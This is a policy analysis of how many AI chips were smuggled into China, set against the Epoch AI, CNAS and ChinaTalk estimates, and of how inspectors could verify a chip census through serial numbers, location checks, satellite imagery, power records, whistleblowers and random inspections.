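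Epoch AI converts the sum into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. One dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million of it. If sales had continued at that pace all year, they would have totaled 176,000 H100e, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range for 2025. But the quarter was unusual, and Epoch AI notes that gray-market demand seemed to weaken after the US lifted the H20 restriction in July.

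The Supermicro indictment may already cover some of these chips, because the $510 million in shipments that prosecutors dated and priced fell within the same three months. The *Financial Times* repeatedly named Supermicro as a brand popular on the black market, but it also named Dell and Asus and did not give each brand's share.

### Epoch AI: the same total from two directions

A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total twice, once from cases of diversion outside China and once from resale within it. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

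The diversion estimate starts with the known allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e, including 252,000 from Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI then uses a median of 80% for the share of allegations that are accurate. It uses a median of 25% for the *detection rate*, the share of smuggled chips that prosecutors or journalists ever learn about.

The simplest version of the calculation is:

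282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

Epoch AI's median for the diversion estimate is only 530,000. Most of the difference comes from doubts about individual cases, which Epoch AI applies before the general 80%. Taking the middle of its ranges (half to all of the Supermicro servers, none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips) leaves about 106,000 H100e from Supermicro and 55,000 from Megaspeed. With the 30,000 from smaller cases, the starting figure drops from 282,000 to about 191,000:

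191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI also allows for uncertainty in the smaller cases, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. Multiplying medians by hand also does not exactly reproduce a simulation's median when the inputs have lopsided ranges.

### The detection rate

A detection rate of 25% means that for every chip on the list, three others went unnoticed. Epoch AI based this figure on estimates of how much tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) is detected. It thinks smuggled chips are easier to detect than some other contraband because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has checked it by inspecting a random sample of Chinese data centers to see how many smuggled chips prosecutors missed.

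Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, while a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The medians are nearly the same, so the choice of range hardly changes the central estimate, but it changes the low end more. In the hand calculation, a detection rate of 80% gives a total of 191,000 H100e, a rate of 60% gives about 255,000, and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI's published range for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, which could come from either version once the other uncertainties are included.

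Applying a single rate to every case is a stronger assumption than the choice between 60% and 80%. An operation that buys billions of dollars of servers probably attracts attention more easily than a dealer with a few hundred chips. If Supermicro and Megaspeed were the only operations of their size, the rate would apply only to the smaller cases. The 30,000 H100e in those cases would then represent 120,000, and the total would be about 225,000 after the discount for accuracy. If another operation as large as Supermicro went undetected, the single rate would be closer to the truth.

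The detection rate also determines how to treat new cases. Adding Greg Lui's alleged shipments to Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000, for example, would count them twice if the allegations are true, because the estimate already includes smuggling that nobody had noticed by April. His case would move some of the total from undetected to detected, which is a reason to raise the detection rate slightly.

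### Counting the gray market

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method of multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller. It kept the range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting on their number. The *New York Times* had found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell controlled chips in August 2024 and spoken to 11 of them. One seller told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

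Epoch AI assumed that each seller moved between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, the annual equivalent of the CNAS figures. If sales follow the skewed distribution usual for such quantities, a typical seller moves about 1,600 chips a year, but a few very large ones raise the average to about 2,700. For April to July 2025, Epoch AI raised the upper limit to 40,000 to include dealers as large as Gate of the Era.

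Epoch AI changed how the simulation varies sales between sellers, letting each seller's sales vary around a level that the whole market shares. If every seller in a simulated year sold the same randomly chosen amount, one high draw would make the whole market very large and the range of estimates too wide. Drawing separately for each seller would make the range too narrow, because the high and low draws would cancel out.

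Some chips never pass through a dealer because the final user arranges the import. Epoch AI guesses that 82% of chips go through intermediaries and scales up its result to cover the rest. This gives the resale estimate a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The estimate could be too high if dealers sell to one another, since Epoch AI could then count the same chip twice.

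Epoch AI combined the two estimates by taking a weighted average of their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure. Both sets of results include a few extremely high totals but no equally extreme low ones, since a total cannot fall below zero, so averaging pulls the median up.

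Averaging also narrows the range, from 180,000–1.6 million and 230,000–2.3 million to 290,000–1.6 million. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. If Epoch AI had picked one of the two at random in each run, the range would have been about as wide as the original ones.

### Why the overlap between the lists does not give a total

Epoch AI's lists of diverted and resold chips look like two samples of the same population of smuggled chips, as in capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Biologists might catch, mark and release 100 fish in a pond, then later catch another 100. If 20 of the second 100 are marked, about a fifth of all the fish are marked, so the pond holds about 500.

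The diversion list contains about 157,000 chips. The resale list contains about 33,000, most of them from the *Financial Times* report. Five entries, totaling about 9,300 chips, appear on both lists. The capture-recapture formula would give 157,000 × 33,000 ÷ 9,300, or about 560,000 chips.

This figure is meaningless, though it looks plausible. The formula requires two independent catches, but the five shared entries exist because journalists learned about both ends of the same deals and Epoch AI entered each deal on both lists. The formula also requires every chip to have the same chance of being caught, but prosecutors and reporters are both more likely to notice a $120 million order than a box of eight chips.

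Above all, the size of the overlap is unknown. If all 24,000 chips in the *Financial Times* report came from the Supermicro shipments, every chip on the resale list would also be on the diversion list. The formula would then give a total of 157,000 chips, implying that the diversion list was complete. Inspectors inside China could estimate the overlap better by comparing serial numbers from a random sample of racks with those of servers that prosecutors believe were diverted.

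### How much the agreement is worth

Epoch AI's medians are higher than the others in both years, and the gap is larger in H100e than in chips:

| Median | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

About half of the total gap comes from assumptions about which chip models smugglers bought. Epoch AI counts fewer A100s in 2024 and more B200s and B300s in 2025, partly because of Megaspeed's missing chips. Each group's median falls within the other groups' ranges.

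But the three estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers in 2024 and its usual range for sales per seller from CNAS too. All three relied on the same few newspaper investigations, and both 2026 estimates use the Supermicro indictment. If reporters exaggerated the number of working dealers, all three estimates would be too high. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the most independent part, since it depends mostly on court papers and on Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites.

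Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared China's and Malaysia's customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

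National trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a port without counting as its exports, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, the gap in the trade figures is evidence from sources that none of the three estimates used. It covers only one route, so it fits a total in the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips better than one in the tens of thousands.

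By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The same chips would be about a third of the compute in China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia as calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", which may refer to the global share.

The main problem for an inspector is the width of the ranges. If China declared 450,000 H100e of smuggled chips, the figure would nearly match ChinaTalk's median, but by Epoch AI's estimate it could leave out more than a million H100e. Some smuggled chips will also have burned out, and ChinaTalk did not subtract them. An inspector could use the estimates to show that a declaration of 50,000 H100e was almost certainly incomplete, but not to show that a declaration of 450,000 was complete.

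### New evidence since April 2026

Two later reports could change the totals considerably. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia visited more Megaspeed warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the company's chips. Nvidia has not said how many it found there. According to Bloomberg, two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right and none of the chips went to China, removing Megaspeed lowers the hand calculation from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e.

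The other report suggests a higher count. Two unnamed people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than in all the known allegations Epoch AI lists, and about half its median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025. But the claim rests on those two people, and Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many of these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

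None of the three estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI thought that looser controls and the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling, but it made no forecast. Legal sales have replaced little of the smuggled supply. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November under the new policy. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's 2025 rate, the total would pass 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026, and at half that rate it would be about 900,000. Nobody has published the evidence on sellers, prices or new routes that would show which figure is closer.

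## What smuggling removes from the records a census would use

Estimates of smuggling are totals, but inspectors would check individual chips. For each chip, they would need evidence that it exists, of who holds it and where, and that the machine in the rack is the one on the list. Smuggling damages some of this evidence far more than the rest.

### Four gaps in a chip's record

A chip's *existence* is unknown if the people counting have no record that anybody made it. Its *holder* is unknown if the records stop at a company that no longer has it. Its *location* is unknown if no record shows which building it is in. Its *identity* is false if the label, serial number or description in the records belongs to something else.

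Suppose a broker moved an H100 to Shenzhen through a shell company in Malaysia. Nvidia recorded making and selling the chip, and included the revenue in its published quarterly accounts. The false paperwork starts further down the supply chain, so the records still show that the chip exists, but not who holds it or where it is.

Smugglers often use false identities on shipping papers but less often on the machines, so a smuggled server running in a Chinese rack probably still carries its original serial numbers. The clearest alleged examples of false identities on machines are the invented "SANDKYAN" labels and the Supermicro stickers.

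Chips made in China are hard to trace for a different reason. Huawei presumably knows who bought each Ascend 910C, but outsiders cannot see its records, and Epoch AI attributes all Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. ChinaTalk found that two smaller makers, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, had shipped at least 10,000 chips, but it could not find specifications or order numbers. If a Chinese factory sent chips straight to a secret site, outsiders might have no record of them.

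| Chip | Existence | Holder | Location | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sold lawfully to a Chinese company | In Nvidia's records | Buyer on the invoice, unless it resold the chip | Known to the buyer | Normally correct |
| H100 smuggled into China | In Nvidia's records | Records end at a false or former buyer | Records end outside China | Often false on shipping papers, sometimes on the machine |
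| Ascend 910C | In Chinese records only | In Chinese records only | In Chinese records only | No outside record to check it against |
| B200 in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese company | In Nvidia's records | The cloud company | Malaysia | Normally correct |

### Chips made minus chips accounted for

Because the maker's record survives, inspectors can start from production and subtract:

chips made − chips declared − chips scrapped = chips unaccounted for

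Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed, which left about 50,000 imported chips unaccounted for, was a balance of this kind for one company.

Koopmanschap and Barten do a similar calculation for the whole world with Epoch AI's data. Makers had produced about 20.2 million H100e, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. (Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e.) The other 4.5 million are 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China and 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners.

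"Traced" here mostly means that Epoch AI assigned chips to an owner by share of revenue, which is weaker evidence than an inspection would give. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100e. Adding its estimates for xAI (550,000) and the cloud company CoreWeave (850,000) gives 15.7 million, so the traced chips seem to be those of seven American companies. Nvidia discloses roughly what part of its data center sales goes to its biggest customers, analysts estimate how that part divides among them, and Epoch AI adjusts the shares to fit the companies' investment spending.

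Nobody compared serial numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns the chips, not where they are. In a separate project, Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the world total.

The 4.5 million H100e left over are a loose upper bound on what is hidden, because most of them belong to owners who are not hiding anything. Dozens of smaller cloud companies buy from Nvidia. Government-backed projects, mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, made up 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e. China's 1.12 million is about the sum of its lawful Nvidia chips (400,000), Huawei chips (700,000) and AMD chips (20,000), so China could declare all of it without admitting to any smuggling. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for,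 but the one million figure is a judgment with no calculation behind it.

The smuggled chips are probably in the category of 3.36 million H100e, because Epoch AI leaves them out of its Chinese total and assumes that none of the chips it credits to the largest customers were diverted. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be about a fifth of that category.

The balance leaves out some chips. Epoch AI's ownership data cover Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and the other Chinese makers, whose chips total about 204,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count. The ownership figures also exclude Nvidia's inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. A chip counts as sold when it reaches a server builder, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

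Small percentage errors in the large totals also produce large percentage errors in the remainder. Suppose every country joined the halt and estimated world production was 20.2 million H100e. If owners outside China declared 18.3 million, Chinese owners declared 1.1 million, and 200,000 had gone to scrap, 600,000 would be unaccounted for. If the production estimate were 3% too low, the true remainder would be about twice that. Inspectors with access to the chipmakers' ledgers could estimate production much more accurately, since Nvidia does not have to infer its sales from its revenue.

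Inspectors could not establish from ledgers how many smuggled chips have been scrapped. When a lawfully sold chip fails, its owner can return it to the supplier, which leaves a record. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, so an owner who says that 500 of them burned out may have no evidence except the dead chips. If the owner has thrown those away, inspectors cannot distinguish a broken chip from one moved to another building.

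The balance also requires many countries to declare their chips. If only the United States and China did so, every chip in Malaysia, France or the Gulf states would count as unaccounted for, and the remainder would be weak evidence about China.

### What is on Chinese soil

ChinaTalk built its estimate of China's compute by adding up the ways a Chinese company can get it:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
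|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 7 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3 |

The first three lines cover chips inside China and total about 1.8 million H100e. Without the smuggled chips, the total would be about 1.36 million, with a range of 955,000 to 1.67 million from adding the low and high ends of the other two lines. Smuggled chips make up a quarter of the central estimate but about three-fifths of the width of its range. Epoch AI's range for smuggling is even wider.

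The range for lawful imports is narrow because the sellers are public companies and, from late 2022, made special models for China. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the A100s Chinese buyers bought before the controls, when Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere. ChinaTalk's figures include almost 1.5 million H20s, which make up three-quarters of lawfully imported chips but less than half of their compute. A census would have to find a great many fairly weak chips to account for this part of the total.

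The uncertainty about Chinese-made chips comes from unit counts and from the rate ChinaTalk uses to convert the chips, especially Huawei's, into H100e. Both uncertainties would shrink quickly if the makers disclosed their records. But the range does not allow for deliberate concealment, because ChinaTalk relied on company reports and assumed they were honest. Smuggling therefore adds the most to what outsiders don't know about China's stock, but Chinese-made chips may be easier for a government to hide, and there are about twice as many of them as smuggled chips, measured in H100e.

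Estimates of remote access are about as uncertain as estimates of smuggling in absolute terms. ChinaTalk modeled the clusters that Chinese companies use abroad, the largest being a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered access. These chips are outside China and belong on their host countries' registers, so uncertainty about them would not make the count of chips in China less reliable, though it would weaken the halt if Malaysia did not join.

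ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, including remote access, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to roughly 2.8 million. This agreement gives some support to the total, but not to the split between smuggled chips, legal chips and chips used remotely in Johor, because a model needs the same amount of compute whichever of these sources provides it.

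### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own total. The National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power as digital integration gains* (CCPIT, 2026), an article on the site of a Chinese trade-promotion body. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, adds that the figure refers to 16-bit operations.

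An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the official total is about 1.6 million H100e. That is about 240,000 more than ChinaTalk's estimate for China without smuggled chips (1.36 million) and less than its estimate with them (1.8 million). The comparison cannot show whether the state has counted any smuggled chips, because the range for Chinese-made chips alone is more than twice as wide as the 240,000 gap.

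The official total has also grown too fast to be a simple count of installed chips. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) put it at 780,000 PFLOPS in August 2025. It was 1.59 million in December and 2.4 million by the end of June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Each of these two increases equals about 820,000 H100e, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI chips Chinese companies had ever made. Gu reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had forecast about 1.04 million PFLOPS for 2025, a third less than the official December figure. Some of the growth is surely new hardware, but wider coverage or a change of definition probably explains part of it.

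The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) sets out an annual survey of data resources, with returns due by the end of February. Liu (2026), in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, reports that the 1.59 million figure appears in the survey's published results. Banks, state-owned groups under the central government and larger data service companies each report one number for their computing capacity, along with the share of their servers that are built for AI. National laboratories report the compute they own and the compute they rent separately. The forms have no line for a chip's maker, model or serial number, or for the building it is in. Of the four gaps, the survey therefore fills in the holder, but not the location or the identity.

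Some holders do not report their computing capacity. Companies outside the information technology sector with their own data center and more than 100 million yuan in annual revenue fill in a separate form, which has no line for it. The Chinese appliance maker that ordered $120 million worth of chips through the broker "William" would probably be in this group. The National Data Administration may still learn about such clusters, since it can use sources other than this survey for its total.

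The rules create two more problems for using the survey as a census. Laboratories and the cloud companies they rent from may both report the same compute, so adding up the returns could count chips twice. The rules also cite China's Statistics Law, which forbids passing on information that identifies a respondent or using it for anything except statistics. Officials could not lawfully give the returns to foreign inspectors, or use them to check a company's declaration, unless China made an exception.

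China has also built a platform that monitors computing centers directly, which could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS in December 2025 (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). By the end of March 2026 it had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS, or about 72%, CGTN (2026) reported. Science and Technology Daily (2026) gave the share as about 70% in August. The share barely changed while the national total grew quickly, so the unconnected part grew too, from about 510,000 PFLOPS in March to perhaps 720,000 by mid-year.

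There is no evidence that the unconnected centers hold more smuggled chips than the rest. The platform is a reason for modest optimism about a census, because the government already has a live connection to most of the country's AI compute and would have a starting point for its declaration. The connection also means that Beijing would know much more about China's chips than any foreign inspector, at least initially.

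### Matching serial numbers

The most direct fix is to check the chips inspectors see against the makers' sales records. Nvidia and the server builders would supply the serial numbers of everything they had sold, and inspectors would cross off the ones they found in declared data centers. Inspectors would have to read the numbers through software on a running machine, because the Supermicro replicas allegedly carried the right stickers.

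The ledger would list a smuggled H100 in a declared building as a sale to a company in Malaysia or Singapore. An inspector at the building would correct the holder and the location. Smuggling therefore causes little lasting error in the count of declared chips.

If nobody declares a chip, its serial number stays on the list of missing chips, and the ledger shows only the last recorded buyer. If most of the missing chips trace back to three pass-through buyers, investigators still know whom to question and roughly which models to look for, but not which province to search.

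Serial numbers could also be used to test how complete a declaration is. Suppose American prosecutors have the serial numbers of 16,000 chips that they believe went to China. If 12,000 of them appear in declared data centers, the declaration covers three-quarters of that group. If the declared sites contain 450,000 H100e of smuggled chips, the same ratio would put the true total at about 600,000 H100e, with 150,000 missing from the declaration.

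The test has two weaknesses. Chips that prosecutors know about mostly came through large operations, and their owners may be more or less willing to declare them than the customers of small dealers. If the Chinese government knew which numbers were on the list, it could defeat the test by making sure that those chips were declared, so the United States would have to keep the list secret until the declaration was final.

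All of this depends on private companies' records. Nvidia has records of its chips, and server builders have records of which chips went into which server, so inspectors would need both. The combined records would reveal customers worldwide, and matching a Chinese company's chips against them would show American investigators which intermediary had supplied the company. For Chinese-made chips, China would have to open its chipmakers' records, and inspectors would also need to check production at the factories.

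### Location verification

*Location verification* is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version that measures how long the chip takes to respond to servers in known places.

A server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, just across the strait. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a two-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds.

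The test can prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. A slow response might come from a chip in Beijing or from one on a congested network in Johor. A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, broken, or switched off.

According to Scher and Thiergart, the method's weak point is the private key. Someone could extract it from a chip and put it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would respond promptly while the chip ran in China. They think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method. Its advantages are that it requires no visit to the data center and can reveal only the chip's general location, which matters to governments that do not want to disclose exact sites.

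Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also reports where chips are. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, argues that adding location would take little technical change because chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use. Trade associations first want proof that the method works at global scale. The CAIS Action Fund calls that demand circular because only deployment could provide the proof.

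Congress has been considering whether to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would order the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, with the first requirements due 180 days after enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1. A version published in August 2025 as a proposed amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) allowed a year instead, and would also have covered chips changing hands within a foreign country, such as in a resale inside Malaysia.

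The amendment that Huizenga (2026) offered in June 2026 would instead have the Commerce Department first study which methods could reliably detect diverted chips, and develop incentives for companies to adopt them. In July, sources expected the Senate to add the Chip Security Act to its annual defense bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in that bill.

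Even a strict version of the bill would do little about the chips already in China. It covers future exports, and the hundreds of thousands of H100e that smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025 shipped without any such requirement. Chinese owners have no reason to install the software, and if a chip comes with it, they can disconnect the cluster from the outside internet. American law cannot impose the requirement on Huawei's chips.

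The method would be more useful against new smuggling. If every B300 sold to a Malaysian cloud company had to report once a day, Nvidia would learn within days that 500 of them had stopped reporting. In the Megaspeed case, the gap emerged only when Nvidia compared its sales with what it found at the company's sites. Daily reports wouldn't recover the missing chips, but investigators would soon have a date, a last location and a company to question.

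In a joint halt, the check could also keep declared chips in place after the first count. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners could add a second processor beside existing chips to do the reporting, without waiting for a new generation of hardware. However, someone would first have to find each chip and attach the processor.

### Tracking chips before searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to look for secret data centers but recommend relying more on tracking chips and their supply chain. One reason is that developers are getting better at *distributed training*, in which several data centers work on the same model, so a violator could use many ordinary-looking sites instead of one conspicuous building. Secret data centers may also be hard to detect, and chips are more directly tied to the activity that an agreement would restrict.

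Their other reason is that few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could watch these few companies much more easily than every large building in China. They would also have to watch China's own chip factories, which they could enter only with Beijing's permission.

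Inspectors first locate each chip, either as it leaves the factory or in a declared data center, and then monitor it with cameras or on-chip checks. This works well for chips made after an agreement begins. A chip smuggled in 2024 has a factory record, but nobody monitored it afterward, so tracking cannot resume until somebody declares or finds the chip. Scher and Thiergart write that relying on physical inspections requires preventing chip smuggling.

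They also see a benefit in export controls, which concentrate AI chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments that have to take part in verification. Most of the 3.36 million H100e with smaller or unknown owners are outside China, and the controls help with that part. They don't help with chips smuggled into China despite the controls.

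## How large an undeclared cluster could stay hidden, and how much that matters

Inspectors can use serial numbers to work out that a chip is missing but not where it is, so to find undeclared chips they would have to find the buildings that house them. How easily they could do that depends mostly on the cluster's size, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a large cluster needs conspicuous outdoor equipment to remove it.

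### What a satellite can see

A cluster of 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts (MW), as much as roughly 8,000 American homes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its servers would fit in about 2,000 square meters, but removing the heat would require rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with an array of tall towers beside it is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to spot in a satellite image.

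For cooling, a cluster of 1,000 H100e needs only air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. A cluster of 100 H100e fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, the kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and they need permission to fly over the country.

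Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites above about 10,000 H100e if nobody was trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to find. The threshold depends on a site's power, and newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10 MW building full of B200s would hold more than 10,000 H100e.

An owner who did want to hide a cluster could put it inside a large factory. Many large factories already have cooling towers, and a 2,000-square-meter computer hall would take up only a corner of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze such schemes, and they describe the evidence on concealment as very uncertain. They think inspectors could not rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their only upper limit comes from the production balance, which leaves about a million H100e that nobody can trace.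 That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China through 2025.

### The four small sites behind the threshold

The 10 MW threshold rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to find data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. At least one of the four was a small university cluster.

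Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could find 40% of small sites would still miss all four about 13% of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW (roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100e), so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

The experiment could also make the search look easier than it would be. Clymer had to use known data centers, whose owners had not disguised them. A perfect score on large sites also does not show how many ordinary factories the classifier would flag by mistake, and inspectors would have to check those too. However, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can.

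### Power records and suppliers

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night than during the day, while a data center's consumption stays nearly flat, so inspectors with access to utility records could look for large, steady loads.

The list of candidates would be short at 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide, which probably undercounts Chinese ones. For 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100e, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power. Some other large users also have flat loads, including refrigerated warehouses, factories that run around the clock, and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest drawing up to 500 MW.

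State-owned companies run China's grid, so foreign inspectors would see its power records only if Beijing cooperated. A government hiding a cluster could alter the records or give the site its own generators. The records would therefore be more useful for detecting a company that was hiding chips from the government than for detecting a cluster the government itself was hiding.

Makers of large chillers and transformers are another source, since they know where they delivered the equipment. Building permits and company documents also record construction. Smaller sites leave fewer such traces and employ fewer people who could talk about them.

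### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into six layers. They want the layers to be largely independent, so that a violator who defeats one still has to get past the others. Most of the team works at the research organization RAND, and they drew on 18 expert interviews.

Three of the layers are technical. Security features built into a chip could log what it does. Taps on the network cables could copy the data that passes between chips, for inspectors to compare with the declared work. Sensors could measure power use, for example, to show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

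The technical layers are of limited use against a hidden cluster, because someone has to find the building before they can attach a tap or a sensor to the equipment. A smuggled H100 could keep a log, but nobody outside could read it. The remaining sources of evidence are the people who built the site, run it or know someone who does. Baker and colleagues consider personnel-based layers the most readily available, because they need no new technology, but rate their effectiveness as unclear. It depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

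They also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A cluster of 16 H100e, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, is far below that scale.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) covers how to find secret projects in more detail. It lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Aaron Scher, who also led the work on the draft agreement, models his whistleblower proposal on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter a great deal to an engineer in a secret Chinese state project.

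Intelligence agencies could watch payments for signs of chip rentals or hiring. Police could run sting operations in which an agent offers to rent chips to a secret project or asks to buy them. Interviewers could question researchers and compare their accounts. Scher also includes lie detectors. He notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs work as screening tools, but he thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

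Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only the chips and data centers have a notable physical footprint. Baker and colleagues point out that intelligence is also hard for third parties to verify. If the United States accused China of hiding a cluster based on an intercepted phone call, other governments would have to decide whether to believe it. A physical inspection could settle the question. Scher wants a right to inspect any site at short notice, with no right of refusal, modeled on the "challenge inspections" in the Chemical Weapons Convention. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under that convention.

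### Random inspections and tips

Inspectors could also visit sites at random. Suppose there are 10,000 buildings in China that could house a cluster, five of them do, and inspectors visit 500. Each hidden site has a 95% chance of escaping, so the chance that inspectors find at least one is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

A large inspection team making 500 visits in a year would have a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five hidden sites. The exact formula, which accounts for inspectors never visiting the same building twice, gives nearly the same answer. If there were only one hidden site, the chance would be 5%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, inspectors would have to visit about 4,500 buildings.

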